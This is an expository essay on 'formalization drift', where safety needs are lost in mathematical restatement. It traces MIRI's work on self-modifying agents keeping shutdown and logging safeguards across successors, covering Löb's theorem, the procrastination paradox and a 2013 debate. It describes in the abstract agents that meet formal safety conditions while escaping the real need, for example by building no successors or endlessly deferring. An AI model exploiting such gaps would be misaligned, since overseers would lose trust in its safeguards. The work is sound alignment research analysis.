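# Formalization Drift: When Alignment Needs Are Restated as Mathematical Problems

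## How a mathematical restatement can lose the safety need behind it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than any that exist yet. Researchers can't run experiments on systems that don't exist, but they can write down simplified mathematical models of them and prove things about the models. This requires formalization, which means turning a worry stated in ordinary language into a problem with defined objects, stated assumptions and a condition for counting as solved.

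Formalization drift occurs when someone solves the mathematical problem but the safety worry behind it remains. The phrase is not an established technical term. The closest wording in print comes from work on computer-checked proof. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, use "theory drift" for a build-up of individually accepted edits that changes a proof task without anyone deciding to change it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) and *FormalScience* (2026) both apply "drift" to mismatches between a statement in ordinary prose and its translation into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In all three papers, the informal original is a piece of mathematics, physics or engineering and is already fairly precise. Safety needs are less precise, which leaves more room for a mathematical restatement to depart from them.

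### From need to theorem and back

The work starts from a safety need, which is a requirement on some real AI system. Researchers argue informally that a certain feature would meet the need. They then write a formal statement of that feature in mathematics and obtain a result, which may be a proof, a refutation or an algorithm. Finally, someone has to apply the result to the original need by claiming that because the theorem holds, the need is met or closer to being met.

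A proof checker, human or mechanical, examines only the steps from a formal statement to a result. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no improvement in checking will extend it to whether the formal statement matches the informal question behind it. They take their argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it in 1988 about computer programs and physical machines. To check mechanically that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q, the checker needs a formal version of Q, S′, to compare it with. But whether S′ means the same as Q is the same problem again, and it recurs with each new formal version until a person judges that some formula says what somebody meant.

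This shows that a proof cannot settle the matter, but it doesn't show that people judge it badly. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, two experts independently labelled 384 machine-written Lean statements, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they were comparing one mathematical statement with another, not with a safety need.

### A small example

Suppose developers have built an AI system with two safeguards. It stops when told to, and it logs what it does. The system will help build its replacement, which will help build the next one. The developers need every successor to keep the safeguards. A researcher writes this need down as follows.

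*For every system s: if agent A builds s, then s has property P.*

An agent A that builds no successors satisfies this condition, because a statement about every successor A builds is vacuously true when there are none. Such an agent is safe in this respect, but the developers expected it to build successors, and the proof tells them nothing about whether those would be safe. Adding "and A builds at least one successor" does not help much, since A could build a single successor that sits idle. If the condition instead requires a useful successor, someone has to define "useful".

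Now let P be "the source code of s contains the shutdown routine". This is attractive because anyone can verify it by reading the code, but a successor can contain the routine and never call it. Suppose the researcher strengthens P to "s stops when told to". The immediate successor may comply and still build a third system that does not, so P must also require that s build only systems that satisfy P. P now covers all later successors, which is what the developers cared about, but it is much harder to prove. If the agent itself must prove P for a successor that reasons with the same rules, Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle. Alignment researchers took up this result in logic from 2012 onward.

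### Where the meaning goes missing

Whoever formalizes the problem chooses which mathematical object the letter A stands for. It might be a program that can read its own source code and acts only after finding a proof that the action is acceptable. A trained neural network is very different from such a program. A theorem about the program may still have implications for the network, but showing this requires an argument. The same problem occurs in physics. In one example from *FormalScience*, the Lean version of a problem defined a quantum state vector as a single complex number. Lean could check the proof, but the object in it lacked the structure of a quantum state.

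A restatement can also lose the need by assuming unlimited resources. An agent with unlimited computing time in a finite toy world can simulate each candidate successor in every situation and discard the ones that misbehave, so the successor statement is true and easy to prove. A real system must judge a successor it cannot simulate, perhaps because the successor is better at thinking than it is, and this is what made the need hard to meet.

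Small changes to the success condition can also do a lot of damage. Woodcock and his co-authors were developing a controller for two linked water tanks, using ChatGPT to suggest proofs and the proof assistant Isabelle to check them. The original requirement was that the water level stay below the tank's capacity, but a later version allowed it to be below or equal to capacity. Isabelle accepted the new theory, which was consistent, but the runtime monitor would now report a completely full tank as safe, even though it left no margin for a disturbance or a faulty reading.

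The order of two quantifiers can have a similar effect. Kallel and El Louadi recount a case from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. The proof bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. According to a critic they cite, the formal version lets the constant c depend on the packing, but the intended statement needs one c for all packings. Similarly, a developer who has to choose a test in advance needs one test that exposes every unsafe successor. A statement that guarantees only that each unsafe successor is exposed by some test lets the choice of test depend on the successor.

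A mathematical restatement can also lose side conditions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a competition problem whose informal version asks for "a possible solution". The Lean version lost that detail and demanded an extra one. Both statements were correct and provable, but they were not translations of each other. In the successor example, the lost condition was that at least one successor exists.

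A restatement can also add conditions. The tank theorem was supposed to establish four requirements: no overflow, settling within a bounded time, stable tracking of the target level, and availability. By the time the development had grown to sixteen files with no unfinished proofs, the theorem was valid but derived only the first requirement and assumed the other three. In an audit, Woodcock and colleagues found material changes in 16 of the 100 original declarations, some necessary and some harmless. They counted this change among the most serious.

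The result was also exported under an impressive name, "double_tank_end_to_end_assurance", and a reader who saw only that name would assume that all four requirements had been proved. AI researchers have long complained about such names. A memo quoted in the forum post *Dreams of AI alignment* blamed much of the simple-mindedness in AI programs on programmers who labelled their data structures "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". If the researcher in the successor example calls property P "safety", the theorem reads "every successor is safe", and some readers will take that literally.

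### Carnap's account and Strawson's objection

Philosophers were arguing about this kind of replacement long before anyone tried it on AI. Rudolf Carnap, one of the leading logical empiricists of the twentieth century, called it explication: putting an exact concept in the place of an inexact one for some purpose. He wanted the inexact concept clarified first, informally, with examples and counterexamples, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* article notes. He then judged the replacement by four standards, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap sets out:

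- similarity to the original concept, so that the new one serves the intended uses of the old;
- exactness, meaning that clear rules govern its use;
- fruitfulness, meaning that it helps people to state laws or prove theorems;
- simplicity, once the other standards are met.

All of these are matters of degree, and Carnap allowed a new concept to differ greatly from the original if it was more useful. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful for biology.

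Narrowing a concept to make theorems easier to prove is riskier in safety work. If researchers judge a definition by the theorems it yields, they always have a reason to drop cases that resist proof, and those may include the case that prompted the worry. For example, a definition of "successor" that excludes systems humans train on the agent's output could yield a tidy theory, but it would miss one obvious way for an AI system to shape the next one.

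P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected in 1963 that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is not to solve a philosophical problem about it "but to change the subject". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that there is more to the objection than this slogan, and reconstructs it with a plate that feels warm to one person and cold to another. The plate cannot be both, and there seems no reason to say that only one person is wrong, so it seems to be neither. Switching from warmth to temperature removes the puzzle, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on how anyone feels, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in the original reasoning. Strawson granted that a replacement kept close to the original could be of some help, but he thought the help would really come from the remarks connecting the new concept to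 the old one.

Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife properly. Carnap also held that many traditional problems come from vague wording, so nothing is lost if one disappears when the wording improves. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, supports explication but finds the analogy inadequate because the bacteriologist never had a problem about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's inquirer does have a problem about the ordinary concept.

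Safety needs fall somewhere between the two. Alignment researchers are mostly not puzzled by the everyday meaning of "safeguard", so Carnap is right that they should welcome a sharper tool. But they can't use his other reply, because the danger that a successor will ignore its shutdown routine does not come from imprecise English and would remain after everyone adopted the new vocabulary. The microtome analogy also assumes that the job stays the same when the tool changes, whereas in formalization drift the job changes too, and the new tool may be excellent for a job that nobody needed done.

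### What exactness is good for

Making an informal idea exact is still useful. Maher gives a better defence of explication than Carnap did, using the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that seeing something that is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. When the claim is stated in terms of probability, it becomes clear that the answer depends on what else one already knows, which Nicod had not specified. Maher assumed no background evidence, proved that the exact version is false, and then translated the proof back into ordinary terms. It still made sense there, which gave him a good argument against the original claim. The exact version helped him address the informal question without replacing it.

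The successor example works the same way. "Its successors will stay safe" sounds fine and could go unchallenged for years. Once the claim is written with a quantifier, a reader can quickly see that it is trivially true of an agent that builds no successors. The reader also has to ask what "builds" covers. Does an agent build a system if it writes half the code, or if it only recommends a design that humans then follow? A precise claim can be wrong in a way that everyone can see, and the person who made it cannot quietly change what it meant.

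In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021) describes a trap in deconfusion, which is research meant to make a muddled concept clear enough to reason about. A researcher rushes to an ad hoc definition, feels relieved to be back in mathematics, and then studies the definition instead of the idea. Shimi, who came to deconfusion from theoretical computer science, admits to having done this in an earlier post on goal-directedness until another researcher pointed it out. He still calls formalization invaluable, because it keeps ideas stable enough for people to examine without them "constantly changing faces".

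### Bridging assumptions and safety cases

Suppose someone proves that every agent of type M builds only successors with property P, and that P holds throughout the line of descent. To apply this theorem to a real system, a developer also has to assume that the system is an agent of type M in the respects that matter, and that a successor with P will keep its safeguards working in practice. These bridging assumptions are not part of the theorem and usually have no proof. Without them, the theorem applies only to the model.

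A commenter on the forum post *Why theorems* considers theorems of the form "X implies this system is existentially safe", meaning that it poses no threat to humanity's survival. The commenter argues that such a theorem is most useful to someone much more confident of X than they already were of the system's safety. If X implies safety, the probability of safety is at least the probability of X. Someone who gives X a 60 percent chance can therefore conclude that safety is at least 60 percent likely, which adds nothing if they already thought it 80 percent likely. A valid proof can leave people about as worried as before if it depends on a doubtful assumption.

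Safety engineers have a standard place for such assumptions, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for the particular context in which it will operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. A theorem would be part of the evidence, while the bridging assumptions belong in the argument, where a reviewer can ask what supports each of them. The context also matters, because a theorem holds for everything that fits its definitions, while a safety case is about a particular system in a particular use.

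The water tank example shows how to record a missing link openly. In the rebuilt version, the theorem no longer assumes three of its four requirements. It derives all four from an explicit description of the system's recorded behaviour. Some clauses of that description come close to the requirements themselves, so the result depends heavily on whether the modelled pump, sampler and controller behave as described, which nobody has yet proved. Woodcock and colleagues call such a gap between separately formalized layers a "semantic seam", and they logged this one as an open obligation, DT-R011. They can hope to close it with another theorem because both sides are already mathematics. Linking a theorem to a safety need also requires testing, inspection and human judgement, because the need is stated in ordinary language.

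## Safe self-modification becomes a problem about provability, 2012–2014

In the successor example, developers wanted two safeguards to survive every replacement that an AI system helps to build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on an extreme version of this need. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical paper on the subject, describes artificial agents that may far surpass human intelligence once they can improve themselves. Their builders could examine the first version, but later versions might be too numerous and too hard to understand. Each version would therefore have to check the next and decide well whether to hand over to it, even if the next was much more intelligent.

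Small risks add up when a system rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite had a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the system's goals, independently of the others, the goals would survive a thousand rewrites only about 37 percent of the time. This is a reason to want more confidence in each step than testing usually gives, and mathematical proof is an obvious candidate for providing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff stated the need mathematically in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013). Their agents act only when they can prove that the action meets their goal. Such an agent "tiles" if it is willing to build another agent of the same kind, which will build another in turn, as tiles repeat across a floor. The later forum post *Seeking Collaborators* defines tiling more generally. A set of properties tiles if no self-modification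 will change them whenever predecessor and successor both have them. For agents that reason by logic from shared axioms, trust also gets a precise meaning. It comes from being able to prove that later agents' conclusions will be true, according to the *Tiling Agents* entry on the discussion forum LessWrong.

Real AI systems don't decide what to do by searching for proofs. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), the MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares concede that it is unrealistic to have an agent reason about its environment through formal logic, but they thought it a reasonable place to start. Logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they expected a self-improving system to use some form of it whenever it needed very high confidence in what a future version would do. They also expected the difficulties they found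 to have counterparts in systems that don't use proofs. Both expectations are bridging assumptions, and other researchers soon disputed whether the results mattered for real systems.

### What a parent may know about its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required a parent to establish trust in its successor without simulating it or predicting its particular actions. They called this restriction the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who had stressed how hard it is to foresee what a mind smarter than one's own will do. Someone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program. Likewise, if a parent can work out exactly what its successor will do, the successor is hardly smarter than the parent.

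In the formal model, this becomes a restriction on how the parent can refer to the successor's actions. The parent may prove statements about every action the successor takes, and it may read the successor's code to learn, for example, that the motors switch on only after the program has checked a valid proof. It may not run the code in advance to find out which action comes next.

Fallenstein and Soares also model the agent as part of the world it acts on, so its future versions are part of that world too. Leaving its own code unchanged is formally a choice, which the agent has to justify in the same way as a complete redesign. So if an agent can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does, it can't approve leaving itself unchanged either.

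### Löb's theorem

A formal theory is a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving sentences from them. Peano arithmetic (PA) deals with the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, is strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. A proof is a string of symbols, and logicians can code any string as a number, so a theory about numbers can also express facts about proofs, including its own. For example, PA can express the statement "PA proves that there are infinitely many primes".

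Someone who trusts PA will believe, of any sentence, that if PA proves it then it is true. It is natural to expect that PA could prove this as well. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it mostly can't. His theorem applies to any theory T that is at least as strong as PA:

*If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.*

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If PA could prove the modest-sounding statement "If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it could also prove the conjecture itself, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. More generally, T can prove "If T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ, which makes the assurance unnecessary.

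The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and it uses a sentence L built to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Imagine that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ", since that is what L amounts to. T also proves "T proves L", because checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that T can carry out. Together these give a proof of φ.
2. This reasoning is simple enough to repeat inside T. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
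3. Combining line 2 with the supposition, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. The sentence in line 3 is equivalent to L, so T really does prove L.
5. By the reasoning in line 1, T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1, so only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency.

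### The obstacle, line by line

Suppose that a parent, A, is considering whether to build a successor, B. Both have the goal G and both use the theory T.

1. A performs an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
2. B follows the same rule. A can see this from B's code, so T proves "for every action b, if B performs b, then T proves that b achieves G".
3. Before it builds B, A needs a proof that doing so achieves G. A doesn't know which action B will choose, so it needs T to prove "for every action b, if B performs b, then b achieves G".
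4. To get from line 2 to line 3, A needs to drop the words "T proves that". This requires T to prove a general soundness claim: "for every action b, if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this claim only if it already proves that every action b achieves G, however foolish the action.

Whenever the choice of action matters, some actions fail to achieve G. A trustworthy theory won't prove otherwise, so A can't approve B, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. The rule in the 2013 paper is a little looser, since it also permits actions that A can prove won't change anything important, but it has the same gap.

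If B showed A a particular action and its proof, A could check the proof and agree. But A can't give general approval in advance, which is the only useful kind of approval when a successor is faster and smarter than its parent.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle survives when expected utility, a score averaged over the possible outcomes, replaces the all-or-nothing goal. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but unreliable program suggests alternatives, each with a purported proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and if it is faulty, the agent takes the default action. The agent's programmers can easily argue that it does at least as well as its default. Either it takes the default, or it has a proof in T that its action is no worse, and what T proves is true. Suppose the agent considers a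 successor of the same design, with a default at least as good as its own. The same argument would justify choosing the successor, but the agent can't use the last step, because T doesn't prove that what T proves is true.

By Gödel's theorem, any theory that includes this soundness claim about itself as an axiom is inconsistent. In this model, Löb's theorem also yields a proof that every available action is at least as good as the default. An agent that believed this would consider its cautious default no better than any other available action.

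The same difficulty affects an earlier design from outside MIRI, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the machine can't prove that a new version using the same theory would be consistent, or rule out that its present theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a machine that used one might accept any proposed rewrite, including, by luck, the best one. Because the machine can't exclude this possibility, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself alone.

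### Ways around the obstacle and what they cost

One possible repair changes what counts as approval, but it ends up approving every action. It defines an action as acceptable if the action is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition is circular, but logicians have a standard method for building such sentences. It seems to let an agent rely on a proof, or on a proof about a proof, as long as the chain ends in a fact about safety. But for any action, however dangerous, the definition implies that if T proves the action is acceptable, then it is acceptable. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the action is acceptable. This is a small example of formalization drift, since an agent can now satisfy the formal condition without checking anything about safety.

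A less circular version lets the agent act on any finite stack of proofs about proofs. It fails because the parent still needs the soundness claim to get from a proof that such a stack exists to the conclusion that one does.

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, so an agent could approve successors that use ever weaker theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory consist of the one before it plus the claim that whatever the earlier theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, where the argument no longer works. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. Combining all the numbered theories into one doesn't remove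 the limit, because the agent's successor has to use a particular numbered theory and so has only finitely many rewrites left.

The agents also become worse at mathematics as they modify themselves. Logicians illustrate this with a game in which a player cuts heads off a branching hydra that grows new ones after each cut. Every strategy eventually kills the hydra. PA can prove this for hydras of any one height, but not for all heights at once. A theory that adds to PA the assumption that PA is sound can prove it for all heights. An agent that steps down from this stronger theory to PA as part of its supposed self-improvement therefore loses the ability to prove a true statement.

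A sequence of theories would never run out if T₀ asserted the soundness of T₁, T₁ asserted the soundness of T₂, and so on forever. Each theory's definition would then refer to the next, so it isn't obvious that any such theories exist. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits a definition of this type.

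However, the simplest sequence is inconsistent. All its theories follow the same pattern, so adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it proves that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. T₀ also proves that whatever T₁ proves is true. It therefore proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem any such theory that does this is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked the index trick by attaching a condition. In their version, Tₙ includes the statement that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is sound. For any particular n, the condition can be verified in Tₙ by a finite check, so each agent can still approve the next. But shifting every index in general would require proving that no number codes such a proof, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which these theories can't do. The agents can now build successors forever,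 and none of them uses a theory weaker than PA.

The drawback is that the theories prove a false statement. T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, the index trick would work and produce a contradiction. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes the theories of the 2013 paper as consistent but unsound, meaning that they never contradict themselves but do prove some false statements.

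The 2013 paper also has a construction in which every agent uses exactly the same theory. The paper calls this parametric polymorphism, a programmer's term for code that works the same way on any type of data. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. A new axiom is that if κ is greater than 0, then anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

This doesn't lead to a contradiction. If κ is 0, the axiom imposes no condition, so the ordinary whole numbers satisfy the theory. Suppose they also satisfy it when κ is 5. Then everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5. When κ is 6, the axiom requires only that the theorems be true when κ is 6 − 1, or 5, so it holds as well. We can repeat this step to make κ as large as we like.

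When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. A human outside the system knows that κ could be any number, and can infer that the agents are safe for any finite number of steps. The agents can't infer this, because their guarantees depend on κ being greater than 0, which they can't prove in their theory. It is also unclear what κ would represent in a real agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the construction as evidence that the obstacle is avoidable, not as a way for an AI system to think.

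### The procrastination paradox

All these constructions try to give an agent more trust in its successors. Yudkowsky described what can go wrong when it has too much of it in *The procrastination paradox*, another MIRI report from 2013. Fallenstein and Soares tell the story with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces an identical choice at the next step. Suppose that it fully trusts its own later reasoning. It can then argue as follows:

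1. Suppose that I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or leave it alone.
3. If I leave it alone, I will have found an argument that the button still gets pressed later. My arguments are reliable, so it will be.
4. In both cases, someone presses the button.
5. So I don't need to press it now.

The agent does nothing. It repeats the same argument at every later step, so it never presses the button. The name comes from people who keep putting off their work.

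The agent relies on its later self in line 3. If it uses ZFC for its proofs, it can't prove that line, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares see an upside to the Löbian obstacle, since the same lack of self-trust that prevents harmless rewrites also prevents the endless delay. They warn that any good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox affects the endless sequences as well as agents whose theory is inconsistent and can therefore justify any decision. Suppose agent n uses Tₙ and leaves the button alone exactly when Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it. Tₙ can prove that the next agent either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that someone after it will. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, it proves that some later agent presses the button, so agent n leaves it alone. The same reasoning applies to every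 agent, so nobody ever presses the button, even though every theory in the sequence proves that somebody does.

In any endless sequence of theories where each proves that the next is sound on every subject, all the theories are unsound, so the false belief about ZFC was not only a result of the particular condition that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose. The theories can still be consistent, because they are true of number systems that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system, the button gets pressed at a step that comes after every step an agent can reach.

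The paradox also exposes a gap in the formal goal, which was for each agent to be able to approve a successor that reasons as it does. The procrastinating agents meet this goal, but nothing guarantees that any of them will ever press the button. An agent that counts down from T₇ does have this guarantee, because when it reaches T₀ it has no later version whose reasoning it can rely on, so it has to press the button itself. In this respect, the countdown's limit on approvals is useful, although the researchers were trying to remove it.

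No real machine has infinitely many steps in which to put things off, so one can reasonably ask whether this matters. One reply is that even in the imaginary case, people see at once that the button won't be pressed unless somebody presses it. A formal account of self-trust that lets the agent miss this fails to capture the reasoning it was meant to describe.

### Goals that cannot be put off

The procrastinating agent never finds out that it has failed, because at every step it can still press the button later. With many safety goals, such as ensuring that the world is never destroyed, any failure happens at a definite moment.

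Paul Christiano and Fallenstein used this difference at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 to build a new infinite sequence of theories, which Fallenstein wrote up. Each theory asserts only that the next one is consistent, with the same condition about ZFC attached. Consistency is much weaker than soundness, but it is enough for goals of the "never" type. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the world will never be destroyed, but the world was destroyed at step 500. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove the destruction from a calculation of the first 500 steps, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, its theorems about what never happens are true.

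If ZFC is consistent, every theory in this sequence is sound, so the false belief is gone. Each theory proves slightly less than the one before it, but the agents don't keep getting much weaker. Logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, numbers that extend past the finite ones and can't decrease forever. Fallenstein concludes that from some point onward, all the theories have the same strength by this measure.

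However, the trust covers only one type of goal. It works for "do not destroy the world", provided that a computer could in principle calculate what happens up to any given time, but not for "press the button at some point" or "eventually produce something useful". An agent could meet many of the covered goals by doing nothing, much as the agent in the successor example satisfied its formal statement by building no successors.

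Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that care about how much they achieve, as long as they discount the future. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, so the total weight of all future steps is finite. The agent has to prove that an action's total discounted reward is at least as high as the default's. Each total is an infinite sum, but the comparison is equivalent to a claim about finite sums. For every time limit, the reward the action brings up to that limit, plus the most that could still come afterward, must be at least what the default earns by any time. If the rewards and weights are computable, this is a "never" statement, meaning that no finite calculation will show the action falling short. An agent can accept a successor's proof of such a statement, so it can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

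Discounting solves the problem by changing the agent's preferences. The agent in the paradox was indifferent to when the button was pressed, whereas an agent that preferred an earlier press would lower its score with every delay. Whether this change is suitable depends on the safety need. Someone who wants human civilization to last indefinitely may think that no fixed number of years is almost as good, but under discounting some fixed number of years always scores almost as high.

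There is also a limit to how far the trust in Fallenstein's sequence can be strengthened. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) start from a known theorem about 2-consistency, a more demanding property than ordinary consistency: no computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. They ask, as a matter of pure logic, what happens when a sequence is too complicated for a program to list, and find that the answer depends partly on how the sequence is presented. The known theorem is more relevant here than their result, because an AI system would have to work out which theory its successor should use.

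### What the researchers claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that technical methods could avoid the Löbian obstacle but only partly addressed the underlying puzzles about how a rational agent can coherently rely on itself. They extended their model to environments that the agent knows only in part, and sketched what they called a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility. They left open what basic rule a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons with probabilities.

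A year later, Fallenstein and Soares found some cause for optimism in the partial solutions. They described the seven-rewrite agent as not particularly satisfactory and the "never" goals as more promising, but considered a fully satisfying answer still an open problem. It had seemed reasonable to let an agent trust future versions that use the same proof system, and they could show that this led to terrible decisions only after they wrote it down as an axiom. They advised against accepting such plausible reasoning before someone has produced a formal version that provably works.

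*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But by 2014 Fallenstein had found that a probabilistic system designed by Christiano and others to avoid the obstacle ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

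## Does Löb's theorem block the kind of trust that safety needs? The dispute from 2013 to 2021

A reader can accept every proof in the 2013 paper and still doubt that a real AI system would ever need the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Jacob Steinhardt took this position in 2013, and Morgan Rogers defended a different version of it in 2021. Both debated it on LessWrong with people who took the obstacle seriously. The disagreements were almost entirely about the bridging assumptions rather than the mathematics.

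Steinhardt, a graduate student working on machine learning and software verification, was replying to *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (Muehlhauser, 2013). In that post Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, listed Paul Christiano's work on probability and logic among the ideas that could have arrived decades earlier. MIRI's usual case for that work was that Löb's theorem makes it hard for purely logical systems to reason about their own future behaviour, and that probabilities might help. Steinhardt thought this argument came from not thinking concretely enough, and he gave two counterexamples. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without having solved any such problem, and programmers routinely prove facts about how programs will behave, even though Rice's theorem implies that no general method can answer such questions for every program.

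### Picking successors that are easy to check

Program analysis is the field that builds software to check other software. An analyser takes a program and a specification, such as "never reads memory that it has not set aside", and either proves that the program meets the specification, finds a case in which it fails, or gives up. Such tools are possible despite Rice's theorem because they can give up. Steinhardt pointed out that if an AI system's analyser gives up on a proposed change to its code, the system can propose a different change. The system will reject some safe changes this way, but it doesn't have to adopt any change that hasn't been proved safe.

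He sketched this for a program with a routine for choosing actions and a score for how well things are going. Before it replaces the routine, the program must verify that from some time onward the new version will always score higher than the old one. This is probably undecidable for arbitrary replacements. But the program can sort the states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another if some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. A computer can always answer questions about a finite diagram of this kind.

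In the successor example, the states for the logging safeguard are grouped into "logging", "logging paused" and "log deleted". If no chain of arrows leads from the present group to "log deleted", the new routine will never delete the log. If a chain exists, it may be a false alarm, because its arrows can start from different states within a group. The program should then try another candidate.

Steinhardt also expected the requirement on a new version to be relative to the old one, for example that the two behave similarly enough. He thought existing tools were already fairly good at proving this. Another commenter gave the example of an AI system that could replace a slow sorting routine in its code with a faster one. An agent that follows the rule in the 2013 paper can't approve even this change, because the new version reasons just as the agent does. An agent that only has to show that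 the new version will do what the old one would have done can approve it, because it is easy to prove that the two routines return the same lists. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't block changes whose effects an agent can compare directly with its present behaviour.

### The millionth successor

Benja Fallenstein answered Steinhardt. An August 2013 interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), describes her as a Bristol University researcher who studied mathematical models of human and animal behaviour and had attended two MIRI workshops.

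She replied that the Löbian obstacle is that an agent can't approve successors that reason as well as it does, which are the ones it wants, and that this has nothing to do with undecidability. Rice's theorem means that any method will fail to recognise some safe programs, but an agent can manage without those.

Steinhardt had also suggested that every proposed change should come with a proof of its safety. Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work had started from this rule. Anyone who finds the rule reassuring assumes that a change proved safe really is safe. Steinhardt could assume this about the first AI system's proofs, but by Löb's theorem the first system can't prove it about the second system's proofs.

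He might have answered that the first system can check the second in detail, as in his diagrams. Fallenstein had in mind a longer chain, in which each system builds the next, up to a millionth version whose design neither the programmers nor the first system could understand. One can only argue for that version's safety from its ancestry: version 1,000,000 is safe because version 999,999 builds only safe systems, which is true because version 999,998 built it, and so on. The first system would have to argue the same way, which means assuming that its successors will reason correctly.

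A programmer in the thread who had written an analyser added that the human author of such a tool works out the structure of the proof in advance, and the software only fills in the facts. A general AI system would have to invent new proof structures, which an assurance about one fixed structure would not cover.

Steinhardt was not persuaded. He thought that if an extremely naive strategy fails, researchers should look for a less naive one before developing a whole subfield of logic to rescue the original.

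Another commenter's thought experiment suggests what a less naive one might look like. An AI system controls a robot arm in a box that holds baking equipment, a puppy and a button that kills the puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The system may rewrite its own code, but only with the module's approval. Suppose we also require the module to approve only rewrites that leave it intact and in control of the arm. The builders can then prove once, in ordinary mathematics, that no later version will kill the puppy. The system never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound, because the builders have reasoned about the system from outside.

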